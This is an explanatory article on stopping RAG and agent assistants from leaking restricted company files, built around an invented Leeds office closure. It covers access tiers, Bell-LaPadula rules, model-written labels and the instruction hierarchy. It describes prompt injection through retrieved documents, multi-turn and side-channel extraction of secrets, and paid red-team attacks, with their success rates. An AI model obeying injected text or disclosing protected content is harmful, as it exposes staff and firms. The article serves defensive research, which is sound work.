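# Preventing confidential-document leakage in language models: constraint hierarchies, access tiers and how to test them

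## Restricted documents, access tiers and what counts as a leak

Confidential-document leakage occurs when a language model that answers questions from an organisation's files gives someone information from a file that the organisation's rules bar them from reading. Firms now use language models as assistants that search policies, contracts, emails and minutes and then write an answer. The whole staff usually shares one store of documents, so the same question may come from a director allowed to read everything or a new recruit allowed to read very little.

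A file server enforces restrictions by allowing or blocking access to each document. Restrictions are harder to enforce on an assistant because it writes new text based on the documents, and that text can reveal a fact without copying any sentence from the original.

### How an assistant answers from a document store

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. Researchers at Facebook introduced the technique in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It supplies information missing from the model's training, including the firm's files and anything written after the training ended.

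*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, software cuts each document into short passages, or chunks, and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too and fetches the few chunks whose vectors are closest. It then joins those chunks to the question and to the operator's standing instructions. This combined text, called the context, is all the text the model has when it answers. The model writes its reply from the context and from what it learned in training.

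Many assistants also make tool calls, in which the model writes a request, such as a database query or an email, that other software carries out. The result is added to the context for the next step. An agent is a system that works through many such steps towards a goal. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that an agent can give away sensitive information before it answers, in a query it issues, a note it saves to memory or a message it passes to another agent.

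Basic RAG retrieves documents without checking who is asking, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The paper finds RAG in nearly every enterprise deployment and describes the deployer as governing documents that other people wrote for other purposes. A product can add this check. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, searches an index that spans the whole organisation, but according to Microsoft's *semantic index for copilot* it returns a result only to a user who already has access to the content.

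### The Leeds office

The requester is the person or program on whose behalf the model answers. The requester's rights determine what the answer may contain. An access tier is a ranked sensitivity level that the organisation gives to a document. An access list (often ACL, for access-control list) lists the roles or people who may read a particular document. A document's label consists of its tier, its access list and any other policy data attached to it. When a document is split into chunks, each chunk must keep the document's label because it is as confidential as the whole document.

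Take an invented firm whose store holds four documents.

| Document | Tier | Access list | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Public | Anyone | The Leeds lease ends in March; the firm wants lower property costs |
| Staffing policy | Internal | All employees | Hiring rounds and budget deadlines |
| Leeds closure plan | Confidential | Executives and a named project team | The Leeds office closes in February |
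| Board minutes | Restricted | Directors and the company secretary | The board's discussion of the closure |

A team leader in Leeds, cleared for internal documents, asks the assistant what she should plan for next year. The most relevant document in the store is the closure plan, which she is not cleared to read, and a search that ranks by relevance alone will put it at the top. An answer that respects her access rights would use the staffing policy and the annual report to tell her about the hiring rounds, the budget deadlines and the date on the lease.

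### Forms of leak

A leak is any output or action that reveals information about a restricted document that the requester isn't allowed to know under the organisation's policy. "Restricted" covers every document closed to the requester, including both the confidential plan and the board minutes. "Policy" means the organisation's decision about who may know what, not the settings that are supposed to record it. If an action sends text to someone else, such as by email, the same test applies to the recipient instead of the requester.

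*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found only 21 whose main measurement was whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition close to the one above, counting as disclosure any release or reconstruction of protected knowledge beyond what a policy permits. It allows protected knowledge to support an answer as long as the answer does not reveal it. That allowance is hard to use in Leeds because, if the closure plan has improved the advice, a reader may be able to infer the plan from the advice.

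The most obvious kind of leak is quotation, where the answer reproduces a sentence of the plan. Software can catch this by comparing strings, but it misses a paraphrase that reveals the same fact, such as "Leeds will shut towards the end of winter". Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A filter against short runs of copied text cut verbatim copying to 0.0%, but an attacker who asked three questions in a row, adapting them to the model's answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

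Advice can leak a closure without mentioning it. A team leader told to avoid a long lease on extra parking spaces may well wonder why. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested for such hints by giving models a secret word, forbidding them to mention or suggest it, and asking for a story. The word never appeared, but a second model, shown two stories and asked which was written under a given word, was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the instruction was to avoid everything associated with the word, most scores fell well below 50% because the stories now conspicuously avoided the subject, and reversing the guesses recovered most of the signal. Short jokes gave nothing away, and only one of five models leaked in five-paragraph essays. A reply about budgets leaves less freedom than a story, so these rates probably overstate the danger in an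 office assistant, though open-ended advice falls somewhere in between.

A model's replies can contain traces of confidential information too faint for a human reader to notice. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models that refused every direct request for a number held in their context. A decoding program trained on a model's harmless replies still recovered four-digit numbers exactly in 82% of cases for the most exposed model. The attacker must know the number's length and have practised on the same model, which is more than a team leader will do. The result still matters for defining a leak, because the usual automated judge checks only for quotation, paraphrase and direct implication, and would have passed all those replies.

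A leak may also be spread over several answers. Suppose the team leader asks when to replace the laptops, whether to take on a trainee in spring and which rooms to book for April, and the assistant, with the plan in its context, advises her each time to commit to nothing after February. Each reply is unremarkable on its own, but together they could reveal part of the plan. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) uses the term compositional leakage for sensitive information that emerges only when someone combines individually harmless outputs. Lahjouji and Colaco use the term only when the leak takes two or more responses, and call it inference when one response is enough.

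Finally, a refusal can confirm what it withholds. "I cannot discuss the Leeds closure plan" reveals that the plan exists, even though it withholds the date. Vaguer wording does not help much if the assistant refuses only when there is something to hide. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a model's refusal to repeat an item showed that the item overlapped with its secret. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, ask that a system's reports on the state of its own records leak no protected metadata. The safe reply to the team leader is the one the assistant would give if the firm had no closure plan.

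### Hard cases

Suppose the context contains only the annual report and the staffing policy. The assistant uses the lease date and the pressure on property costs to suggest that the Leeds office might move or close. The suggestion is correct, but it is not a leak, because the assistant would have written the same thing if the confidential plan had been to double the size of the office. A tester can settle most doubtful cases by asking whether changing the restricted document would change what the requester sees. Computer scientists call the strict form of this test noninterference. Suppressing the lease date because it points towards the plan would be over-blocking, which means withholding information that the requester is entitled to.

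It is harder to judge whether an answer is a leak when the plan was also in the context, because one answer cannot show whether the model reasoned from the report or from the plan. If the team leader makes the guess herself and asks the assistant to confirm it, a "yes" is a leak even though she supplied the content. Such requests seem to be unusually effective. In the experiments with cooperating agents in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), requests for confirmation drew disclosures at a rate of 25.9%, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of message.

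A false statement can still leak information. If the assistant has the plan in its context and writes that Leeds will close in June, it has leaked the closure even though the month is wrong. If it invents a closure with no plan in its context, the answer may do damage but reveals nothing. A flat denial also reveals nothing, provided the assistant would give it whether or not a plan existed. But it deceives the user, which is a separate reason for a firm not to want it.

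A requester may have permission to read a document she was never meant to see. If someone saved the closure plan in a folder open to all employees, Copilot would treat it as available to her. Microsoft states that the product shows only data a user has at least permission to view, and it leaves customers to set those permissions properly. If the firm had reserved the plan for executives, the open folder contradicts that policy and Copilot's answer is a leak. If the firm had never decided who could read the plan, no rule denied her access, and the fault is the lack of a rule.

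### Where protection fails, and under what pressure

That last case shows why it helps to ask where protection failed as well as whether it did. The policy itself may be at fault, as when an organisation gives far more people access than their work requires, which is known as oversharing. Or the policy may be sound but the label wrong. If a manager copies the confidential February date into the staffing policy, which is labelled internal, every later check will let it through. Bodea and colleagues describe a common way this happens, in which people put sensitive details into documents without realising that the files will later be indexed.

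Enforcement can fail even when the policy and the label are both correct. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that in January 2026 Copilot Chat was processing emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts, despite policies meant to exclude them. Microsoft blamed a code issue and said that nobody gained access to anything they were not already authorised to see. If so, enforcement failed without a leak, because the emails went back to the users who wrote them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a more damaging hypothetical case, in which a junior developer asks about a project's financial risks and receives content from a restricted salary file because the retrieval software did not check the developer's permissions against the access list.

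Finally, protection can fail when someone infers a secret from material they are allowed to see. The team leader might compare the lease date with a gap in the hiring rounds and correctly conclude that Leeds is closing. Every component has worked, and the assistant has leaked nothing by the comparison above, but the team leader has still learned the secret. Only changing the policy or the labels on the permitted material would have prevented this.

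A user need not be hostile to put these defences under pressure. An ordinary question like the team leader's is enough when the plan is the best match for it. If she had heard a rumour, she might also ask twenty narrower questions out of curiosity, all within her rights as a user of the system. Bodea and colleagues found that research on protecting the underlying documents had focused much less on exposure to unauthorised colleagues than on removing personal data from answers. Asking more questions may not reveal much more, however. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, most first-time disclosures came early in an exchange and later turns added little, although a count of disclosed values may miss a conclusion that a reader pieces together from replies containing none of them.

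The remaining source of pressure is prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. This is possible because the operator's rules and retrieved pages both reach the model as text in its context. An outsider whose brochure or job application ends up in the store can therefore try to direct the assistant without changing the model or the visible question, as Xu and colleagues observe. The requester may be innocent, and if the assistant can send email, it may send the plan outside the firm without her noticing.

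Systems apply the policy in one of two ways. Under refusal-based enforcement, the restricted text is in the model's context and the operator relies on the model not to disclose it. The model must then be told who is asking. *TRAP* (2026), a test of resistance to extraction attempts, adds a sentence to the query saying, for example, that the current user is a general employee without access to contract documents. Under structural enforcement, code outside the model prevents restricted text from reaching the model, or prevents output derived from that text from reaching an unauthorised reader. The component that permits or denies each flow according to the labels is called a gate. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, places a gate at retrieval, where the system must check both that the document is relevant and that this user may have it for this purpose. In Leeds,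 a refusal-based assistant would have the closure plan in its context and would have to answer without disclosing it, while a gate at retrieval would discard the plan before the model received anything.

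## Who sets the rules: labels, access lists and oversharing

A gate at retrieval discards the closure plan only if the plan's label bars the team leader from it. Someone has to write that label, which contains two kinds of rule: a tier that ranks the content's sensitivity and an access list that names who may read it. The two are easy to confuse because more sensitive files usually have fewer permitted readers. But a finance manager in the Leeds firm who is cleared for confidential documents still can't read the plan if she isn't on the closure project team, because the access list excludes her.

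### Clearance and need-to-know

Governments and armed forces applied both rules to paper files. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, turned them into conditions that a shared computer could check. In their model a subject is a running program that stands in for a user, and an object is a file or anything else the program might open. Every subject has a clearance and every object has a classification, both on the same ranked scale. Each also has a set of need-to-know categories, such as project numbers. A subject S may have access to an object O only if both of these conditions hold:

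- clearance(S) ≥ classification(O)
- categories(S) ⊇ categories(O)

The clearance condition, often shortened to "no read up", forbids reading above one's level. The category condition requires S to hold every category attached to O. Bell and LaPadula call it a compromise if the system allows an access that breaks either condition. The finance manager has the clearance but lacks the closure project category, so she fails the test, as a new recruit would.

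US government rules also separate clearance, which applies to a whole level of classified information, from need-to-know, which is someone's decision about one recipient and particular information. *Access to Classified Information* (1995), a presidential order published in the Federal Register, uses "need for access" when an employee requires a particular level of classified information, and "need-to-know" when an authorised holder of specific information determines that someone else requires it. The *need-to-know* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition from a later order and ties the need to a lawful and authorised governmental function.

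Controlling who reads a file isn't enough, because a program that may read the closure plan can copy it into a file with a lower classification. That file's recorded level then no longer matches its contents, and the system has lost control of the secret. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, the third volume of the same study, explains the rule that prevents this, called the *-property or star property and usually shortened to "no write down". Each subject works at a current level no higher than its clearance. It may read objects at or below that level, add to objects at or above it, and both read and change objects only at exactly that level. Categories follow the same pattern.

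Suppose a director asks the Leeds assistant to read the closure plan and then post a note in the staff folder. Under the *-property, the assistant, now working at the confidential level, could not write anything to that internal folder, even a note about the car park. Bell exempts trusted subjects, but only after someone has demonstrated that they will not mix material from different levels. A language model would have trouble qualifying for that exemption, because it composes each answer from everything in its context. The stories that Holtzman and West collected often hinted at a secret word that the models had been instructed to suppress.

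Current AI products use these rules almost unchanged. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), a security framework for AI assistants, gives every label a numerical rank and a set of compartments, then applies "no read up" and "no write down" to them. Its default scale starts with public, internal, confidential and restricted, the same four tiers the Leeds firm uses.

Bell and LaPadula prove that a system that starts out secure stays secure as long as every new access passes the test and nobody changes the labels. They also prove that lowering an object's classification causes no compromise. If someone marks the closure plan public by mistake, the system is still secure by their definition, because the definition requires only that access agree with the labels, not that the labels be right.

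### Why any doctor could read any chart

Most patients' charts in a clinic are about equally sensitive, so tiers alone would let any doctor read any patient's chart. A list of permitted roles would too, since all the doctors have the same role. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to ordinary role-based access control, which grants rights to job roles. Their design adds a register of assignments, which lists the patients each requester has an authorised relationship with.

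A test of the design on an invented clinic paired every requester with every document, giving 2,520 possible requests. The policy permitted 259 of these. Another 367 passed the role check and failed only because the requester was not assigned to the patient or employee concerned. Without the assignment register, the system would have granted 626 requests, more than half of them wrongly.

Thornton and colleagues base their labels on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. Five parameters describe each flow.

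| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Whom the information is about | A patient |
| Sender | Who passes it on | The clinic's document store |
| Recipient | Who receives it | A nurse |
| Information type | What kind of information it is | A blood test result |
| Transmission principle | The terms on which it passes | For the patient's treatment |

An information flow respects contextual integrity only if all five of its parameters conform to the norms of the setting. Sending a patient's test result to their employer instead of a nurse violates those norms, even though the result is equally sensitive in both cases.

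The theory measures a flow against a norm but does not supply the norm. HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, limits who may see a clinical record. As Thornton and colleagues point out, it does not necessarily specify which nurse may open which patient's file, so the clinic must decide. They use the term policy authority for the person, organisation or regulation that sets such rules. Many earlier studies, including the workplace benchmark CI-Work, instead tested whether the model itself could judge which flows were appropriate.

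### Letting a model write the labels

A firm with a million files might have a language model label each one in advance and let ordinary code enforce access. Thornton and colleagues tested this arrangement in a clinic with 105 documents of 21 types and 24 requesters. The requesters were ten patients, eight doctors or nurses, and six people who worked in billing, human resources or IT. The researchers wrote the labels and assignments by hand and used a model only to generate the documents' contents.

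The gate is a short deterministic program, which means that the same inputs always produce the same decision. It checks four things:

1. The requester has an active role.
2. That role is valid in the present setting. A doctor acting as an administrator, for example, does not keep a doctor's access.
3. The role is on the document's access list.
4. If the document's tier requires an assignment, the requester has one to the person the document concerns.

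The gate denies access if any check fails. It never reads the wording of the request, so rephrasing a question cannot widen access. In the full design, it also runs before the system fetches any document text. After a denial, the system can either withhold the document silently or give the model a reason, which the model may repeat, confirming that the document exists.

With the handwritten labels, the gate matched the policy on all 2,520 requests. This shows only that the programmers built the gate correctly. Any later error must therefore come from a label.

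The researchers then replaced the human labeller with seven configurations of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, running one model both with and without extended reasoning. Each model received a document's title, type, subject and full text, along with definitions of the tiers and roles. It also received general guidance, for example that financial records go to billing staff and mental-health records to doctors only. It had to choose a tier and list the permitted roles. The same gate then decided the same 2,520 requests using the model's labels.

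| Configuration | Tier matched | Access list matched | Wrongful releases | Over-blocks | Decisions that varied over five labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
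| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

Every configuration made the policy worse. The models matched the handwritten tier on 78% to 86% of documents, but this was fairly easy because 90 of the 105 documents belonged to types with only one possible tier. They matched the access list on 23% to 80% of documents. When the researchers restored the original label one field at a time, they traced every wrongful release to the access list.

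The raw counts of wrongful releases and over-blocks are hard to compare because the policy denies about nine requests in ten. GPT-5.4's nine wrongful releases are 0.4% of the requests it should have denied, while its 100 over-blocks are 39% of those it should have permitted. For Sonnet 5, the figures are 2.8% and 13%. List matching is also a strict measure, since one extra role counts as a failure even though it may have no effect if the requester still lacks the necessary assignment. This helps explain how GPT-5.4 could match the fewest lists and also cause the fewest wrongful releases.

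The models also differed in how they departed from the policy. Anthropic's models wrongly added roles 2 to 4.5 times as often as they wrongly left them out. GPT-5.4-mini was the only configuration that wrongly left out more roles than it added. A firm's choice of labelling model therefore affects how much its assistant discloses.

Thornton and colleagues had each configuration label every document five times with an identical request. Between 13 and 124 access decisions changed from one labelling to another. With Opus 4.8, wrongful releases ranged from 34 to 57 across runs. A firm that labels its files only once would get one of these results by chance.

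The OpenAI models varied less, but the comparison between providers is not fair because the researchers set the OpenAI models to minimise random variation where they could, while Anthropic's ran at their default settings. A low number of changed decisions also does not guarantee safety. GPT-5.4-nano changed only 13 decisions, but nine of them concerned documents that the policy denied to the requester, whereas none of GPT-5.4's 40 changes did.

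A majority vote over the five labellings did not reliably help. For Sonnet 5, it produced 66 wrongful releases, more than any single run. Turning off extended reasoning in Opus 4.8 slightly improved its access lists, but more of its decisions about forbidden documents then varied between runs.

A separate experiment, run without a gate, used legal rulings instead of the researchers' own labels. Each model had to classify 214 information flows from real court cases in the PrivaCI-Bench benchmark as permitted, prohibited or not governed by HIPAA. The most accurate configuration, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the court-based answer in 87.8% of cases. However, the law prohibited only 20 of the flows, and the model classed 11 of those as permitted. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but even half that rate would be poor protection for medical records.

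### Why the text does not settle who may read it

Thornton and colleagues attribute the gap between tiers and access lists to what each one records. A tier describes the document, so the text is evidence for it, but an access list records a decision about people that the text may not mention. The Leeds closure plan would read the same whether the project team had five members or fifteen, and whether or not the firm had told the Leeds office manager. Two clinics could hold identical blood test results and have different rules about which staff may open them. If the evidence doesn't include the decision, neither a more capable model nor a vote among several guesses can recover it.

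This argument is convincing for labels written from the text alone. It doesn't rule out models writing access lists, because a model with the project team's membership list or the clinic's full rules would have more information. The models in the experiment had some general rules, so some of their errors may have come from applying those rules badly.

The experiment also cannot show how many of the mismatches were errors, because there was only one human annotator, and a second person with the same guidance might have written different lists. This makes the scores for matching the policy less certain, but it does not affect the finding that models give inconsistent labels when they label the same document again. The researchers did not test whether people would be more consistent.

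Other limits affect how far the results apply to a working office. The documents were synthetic and came from one kind of organisation. All 2,520 decisions depend on 105 documents, and a single public pamphlet accounts for 24 of the 259 permitted requests. Nobody tried to deceive the labeller or the gate. Each label covers a whole document, so a record containing both a diagnosis and a billing code can have only one tier. The models' tier mistakes were concentrated in these mixed records. The gate controls which documents reach the model, not what the model writes about them.

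Thornton and colleagues recommend that a model draft the descriptive parts of a label and an accountable person check the parts that set policy, especially the access list. The gate would then enforce the approved label. They have not tested this arrangement. Its success would depend on whether a reviewer could spot a plausible but wrong access list among hundreds of correct ones.

### Old sharing settings in Microsoft 365 Copilot

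Access lists written by people can still go out of date, and Copilot's permission check then lets employees see far more than anyone intended. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) gives the usual causes as sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for companies introducing Copilot.

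This can cause a leak even when every system works correctly. Suppose someone at the Leeds firm opened a project site to all employees in 2019 to share a list of suppliers. In 2026 a manager saves the closure plan there, where it inherits the site's access list. When the team leader asks the assistant about next year, the search ranks the plan first. The permission check allows her to read it, so the assistant tells her about February.

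This is a leak, because the settings contradict the firm's own policy. Thornton and colleagues' gate would also have released the plan if the plan's label had contained the same mistaken list. Bell and LaPadula's conditions would have blocked the release, provided the plan had kept its confidential tier, because the team leader has clearance only for internal documents. A tier can block someone whom the access list wrongly includes, but only if the system checks both.

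The team leader could have found the plan before the firm had an assistant, but she would have had to look for it. Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, told John that permission systems had relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, and that AI agents do not get tired or frustrated. An assistant can therefore turn a harmless old mistake into a leak without changing anyone's access rights.

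It is hard to tell how often this happens. The TikTok sketch in John's title, in which Copilot tells an employee that her job ends in February, is fiction. Bargury says his company, Zenity, has seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access to it, but he gives no figures, and Zenity sells products for controlling such agents. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey by CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. Two-thirds of the organisations surveyed had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears of exposing confidential data. Palmer gives no sample size, and the survey measured worry among CoreView's possible customers rather than the number of leaks.

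### The confidential-mail fault

In January 2026, Copilot Chat failed to enforce a rule that customers had set to exclude mail labelled confidential, and processed such mail in Sent Items and Drafts. It apparently did not process confidential mail in inboxes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026). Microsoft identified the fault, tracked as CW1226324, on 21 January and began rolling out a fix in early February.

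Microsoft assured ITPro that nobody had seen anything they were not authorised to see. It also said that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. The exclusion rule had failed, since Copilot returned mail that the rule covered, so "intact" makes more sense if Microsoft meant that customers' settings and users' reading rights had not changed.

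Whether this was a leak depends on who received the text and what the policy denied to that person. Microsoft says the affected emails were written by the user and stored in the user's own folders. A summary of them would tell the user nothing that the firm wanted to keep from them. TechRadar suggests that Copilot could probably also read incoming messages in the same threads, but those would normally have been addressed to the user too. However, Microsoft is the company responsible, and neither ITPro nor TechRadar reports an independent check of its account.

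Contextual integrity leads to a harsher judgement. The exclusion rule barred Copilot from receiving the mail, regardless of users' access to their own mail. Copilot received it anyway, so the flow broke the customer's norm even if no person learned anything new.

The breach could also lead to a leak later. If a user pasted Copilot's summary into an internal document without the confidential label, colleagues could read information the label had protected, and permission checks would treat the document as merely internal.

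A tester needs the firm to state in writing who may know what, independently of the permission settings under test. Without that statement, a tester who counted every confidential sentence in an answer as a leak would wrongly include the mail fault, and one who relied on the settings would miss the closure plan in the open folder, because the settings allowed the team leader to read it.

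## Constraint hierarchies and refusal: a model told to keep a secret

A firm that has no gate can write its access rule into the model's instructions. The Leeds assistant's context would then contain the closure plan, the firm's order not to reveal it outside the project team, and a question from a team leader who is not on the project team. The order and the question may conflict, and a retrieved document may also contain instructions. A constraint hierarchy specifies in advance which of these takes priority.

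### Required and preferred constraints

The term "constraint hierarchy" comes from constraint programming, in which a programmer states relations that should hold and a solver finds values that satisfy them. *Constraint hierarchies* (Borning, Freeman-Benson and Wilson, 1992) defines it as a set of constraints, each labelled either as required or as preferred at some strength. The solver must satisfy every required constraint. It tries to satisfy the preferences too, but failing to do so is not an error.

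*An Incremental Constraint Solver* (Freeman-Benson, Maloney and Borning, 1990) gives the example of laying out a table in a document. The gap between the rows must be greater than zero, and the whole table should preferably fit on one page. If the table is too long, the solver lets it run on to a second page instead of printing the rows on top of one another.

They write C₀ for the set of required constraints, C₁ for the strongest preferences, C₂ for the next strongest, and so on. Two sets of solutions follow:

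- Admissible solutions: S₀ = {x : x satisfies every constraint in C₀}
- Best solutions: S = {x in S₀ : no y in S₀ is better than x}

The solver compares solutions level by level. Solution x is better than solution y if both satisfy the same constraints above some level and, at that level, x satisfies every constraint that y does and at least one more. No number of weaker preferences can therefore outweigh a stronger one. This makes the scheme attractive for confidentiality, because if secrecy is required and helpfulness only preferred, no gain in helpfulness can justify a disclosure.

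### The instruction hierarchy

Chat models receive their context as a series of messages, each marked with a role. The instruction hierarchy ranks these roles. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024 with three roles, and OpenAI later added one for developers. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, use this order, from highest to lowest:

| Role | Source of the text | In the Leeds office |
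|---|---|---|
| System | The model's provider | General safety rules |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | The firm's rule about the closure plan |
| User | The person asking | The team leader's question |
| Tool | A search engine, database or other program | The retrieved documents |

In a constraint hierarchy, the programmer labels each constraint by its importance. In the instruction hierarchy, an instruction's rank depends on who sent the message, so the firm's preference for bullet points outranks even the team leader's most urgent request.

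Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a set of permitted responses that shrinks as the model takes account of each role. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Going down from the top, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. (Here C stands for a set of responses, not a set of constraints.) Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if some response belongs to both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does

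The model therefore follows a lower-ranking instruction only as far as the higher-ranking ones allow. In the Leeds case, suppose the provider's rules exclude nothing relevant. The firm's rule then removes every response that reveals something about the closure plan, which leaves B₂. The model considers the team leader's question next.

If she asks what to plan for next year, many responses in B₂ answer her using the staffing policy and the annual report. The intersection is therefore not empty, and B₃ consists of helpful answers that reveal nothing about the plan. If she asks which month the office closes, no response in B₂ answers her, so the intersection is empty and B₃ is the same as B₂.

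B₂ still contains many possible replies, including a polite refusal, a summary of the annual report and an unrelated soup recipe. The formula doesn't rank them, so some other part of the model's training must make it pick a sensible one. Whether B₂ contains "I cannot discuss the Leeds closure plan" depends on how the firm worded its rule. That sentence is allowed if the rule bans only stating the date, but not if it bans revealing anything about the plan, including its existence.

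The firm can also undo its own rule by accident. Guo and colleagues include a checking prompt in which the later of two conflicting instructions of the same rank wins. Under that rule, if the developer message forbids disclosure near the top but ends by telling the assistant to answer every question in full, the last line cancels the ban.

Retrieved documents come last. If a supplier's brochure contains an instruction to print the closure plan, no response in B₃ can comply, so the model ignores it. But an instruction to recommend that supplier at the end of each answer conflicts with nothing above it, so under a literal reading of the formula the model would obey. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) applies a stricter rule, under which the model treats text returned by a tool as information and does not follow any instructions in it, even compatible ones. The stricter rule is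 safer for a document store, since outsiders write some of the documents.

### One request, two parts

Suppose the team leader writes, "Give me the deadline for next year's budget and the month the Leeds office closes." She is entitled to the deadline, which is in the staffing policy, but not to the month. If her message counts as one constraint, only a response containing both facts satisfies it. B₂ contains no such response, so the formula drops the whole request. The assistant may then refuse and over-block the deadline.

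The outcome changes if the model treats the message as two constraints and applies them in turn. Some responses in B₂ state the deadline but none state the month, so the model keeps the deadline constraint and drops the other. The level-by-level comparison in Freeman-Benson and colleagues gives the same result because it counts each constraint separately, so a response that satisfies one of two equal preferences beats a response that satisfies neither. But the comparison starts from constraints that a programmer has already separated, and the team leader has no reason to separate hers.

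The formula in *IH-Challenge* has no rule for splitting requests, so the model must split them as it reads. That is easy here because the word "and" shows where to split. It is harder if she asks for a draft budget that allows for anything likely to affect the Leeds office. The permitted and forbidden information then affect the same figures, and a draft with no rent after February would reveal the closure. The correct response is a budget that runs to December, as it would if there were no plan to close the office, even though the firm's executives know that nobody will need it.

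### Authority and confidentiality are different rankings

The instruction hierarchy ranks who may give the model orders. Access tiers and access lists govern what the model may tell to whom. A text can rank low for authority and high for confidentiality:

| Text in the context | Authority | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's rule about the plan | High (developer) | Internal |
| Annual report | Lowest (tool) | Public |
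| Board minutes | Lowest (tool) | Restricted |

A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would ignore any order it found in the board minutes, but the hierarchy would not stop it from revealing the minutes to a new recruit. Only the firm's own rule does that. If the rule covers the closure plan but omits the minutes, the model can leak the minutes without disobeying anyone.

Nor does the hierarchy distinguish a director from a new recruit, since both write user messages and have the same authority over the model.

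Retrieved text is sometimes correct even though it has no authority over the model. Suppose the minutes record a genuine decision that the firm may now tell its managers about the closure. Because the model receives the minutes as retrieved text, they cannot change the firm's rule. McCauley and colleagues distinguish between content supplied for a task and authority delegated to govern that task. The firm's instructions could, for example, tell the assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker, and the checker's output would then be binding. Presenting text in a document as an official decision does not make it binding. The managers in Leeds will get the old answer until someone updates the rule or the label.

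### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers have to train models to follow the hierarchy. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways such training goes wrong. The model may fail a task because the task is difficult rather than because it obeyed the wrong message. If another model judges the responses, the trained model learns from the judge's mistakes. A model can also score well on secrecy by refusing anything that looks sensitive, which makes it useless.

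IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks designed to avoid these problems. Each task has a simple higher-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message that conflicts with it, and a short Python program (the grader) that checks the response. If the instruction is to keep a PIN secret, the grader can check whether the response contains the PIN. The grader depends only on the higher-ranking instruction, so it works whatever text fills the slot.

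During training, a second language model with no safety guardrails fills the slot. This attacker proposes a message, receives feedback on whether the current version of the model passed the grader, and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries. The model under training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the ones that passed more likely. The attacker is not trained, but its messages become harder because it tests them on a model that is improving.

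Anti-overrefusal tasks penalise a model for refusing requests that look forbidden but are harmless. For example, the instructions may give the model a password and state that it is not confidential. The model fails if it refuses to repeat the password.

The grader is better suited to PINs than to closure plans, because code that looks for four digits would miss a hint. Guo and colleagues also tested the model as a maths tutor, with the user trying to extract the answer to a problem, and counted a response as safe if it gave only hints. That is sensible for a tutor, but a hint about the closure plan is a leak.

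### People who keep trying

Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on these tasks and named the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Its average score over 16 tests was 94.1%, up from 84.1% before training.

In the most demanding of these tests, 127 paid workers attacked the models, adjusting their messages in response to the replies. There were 19 types of task, some about secrets and others about banned words or output formats. Everyone who beat a given model on a given type of task split a bounty, usually $510, so each winner earned the most on the hardest targets.

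| Model | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attack succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

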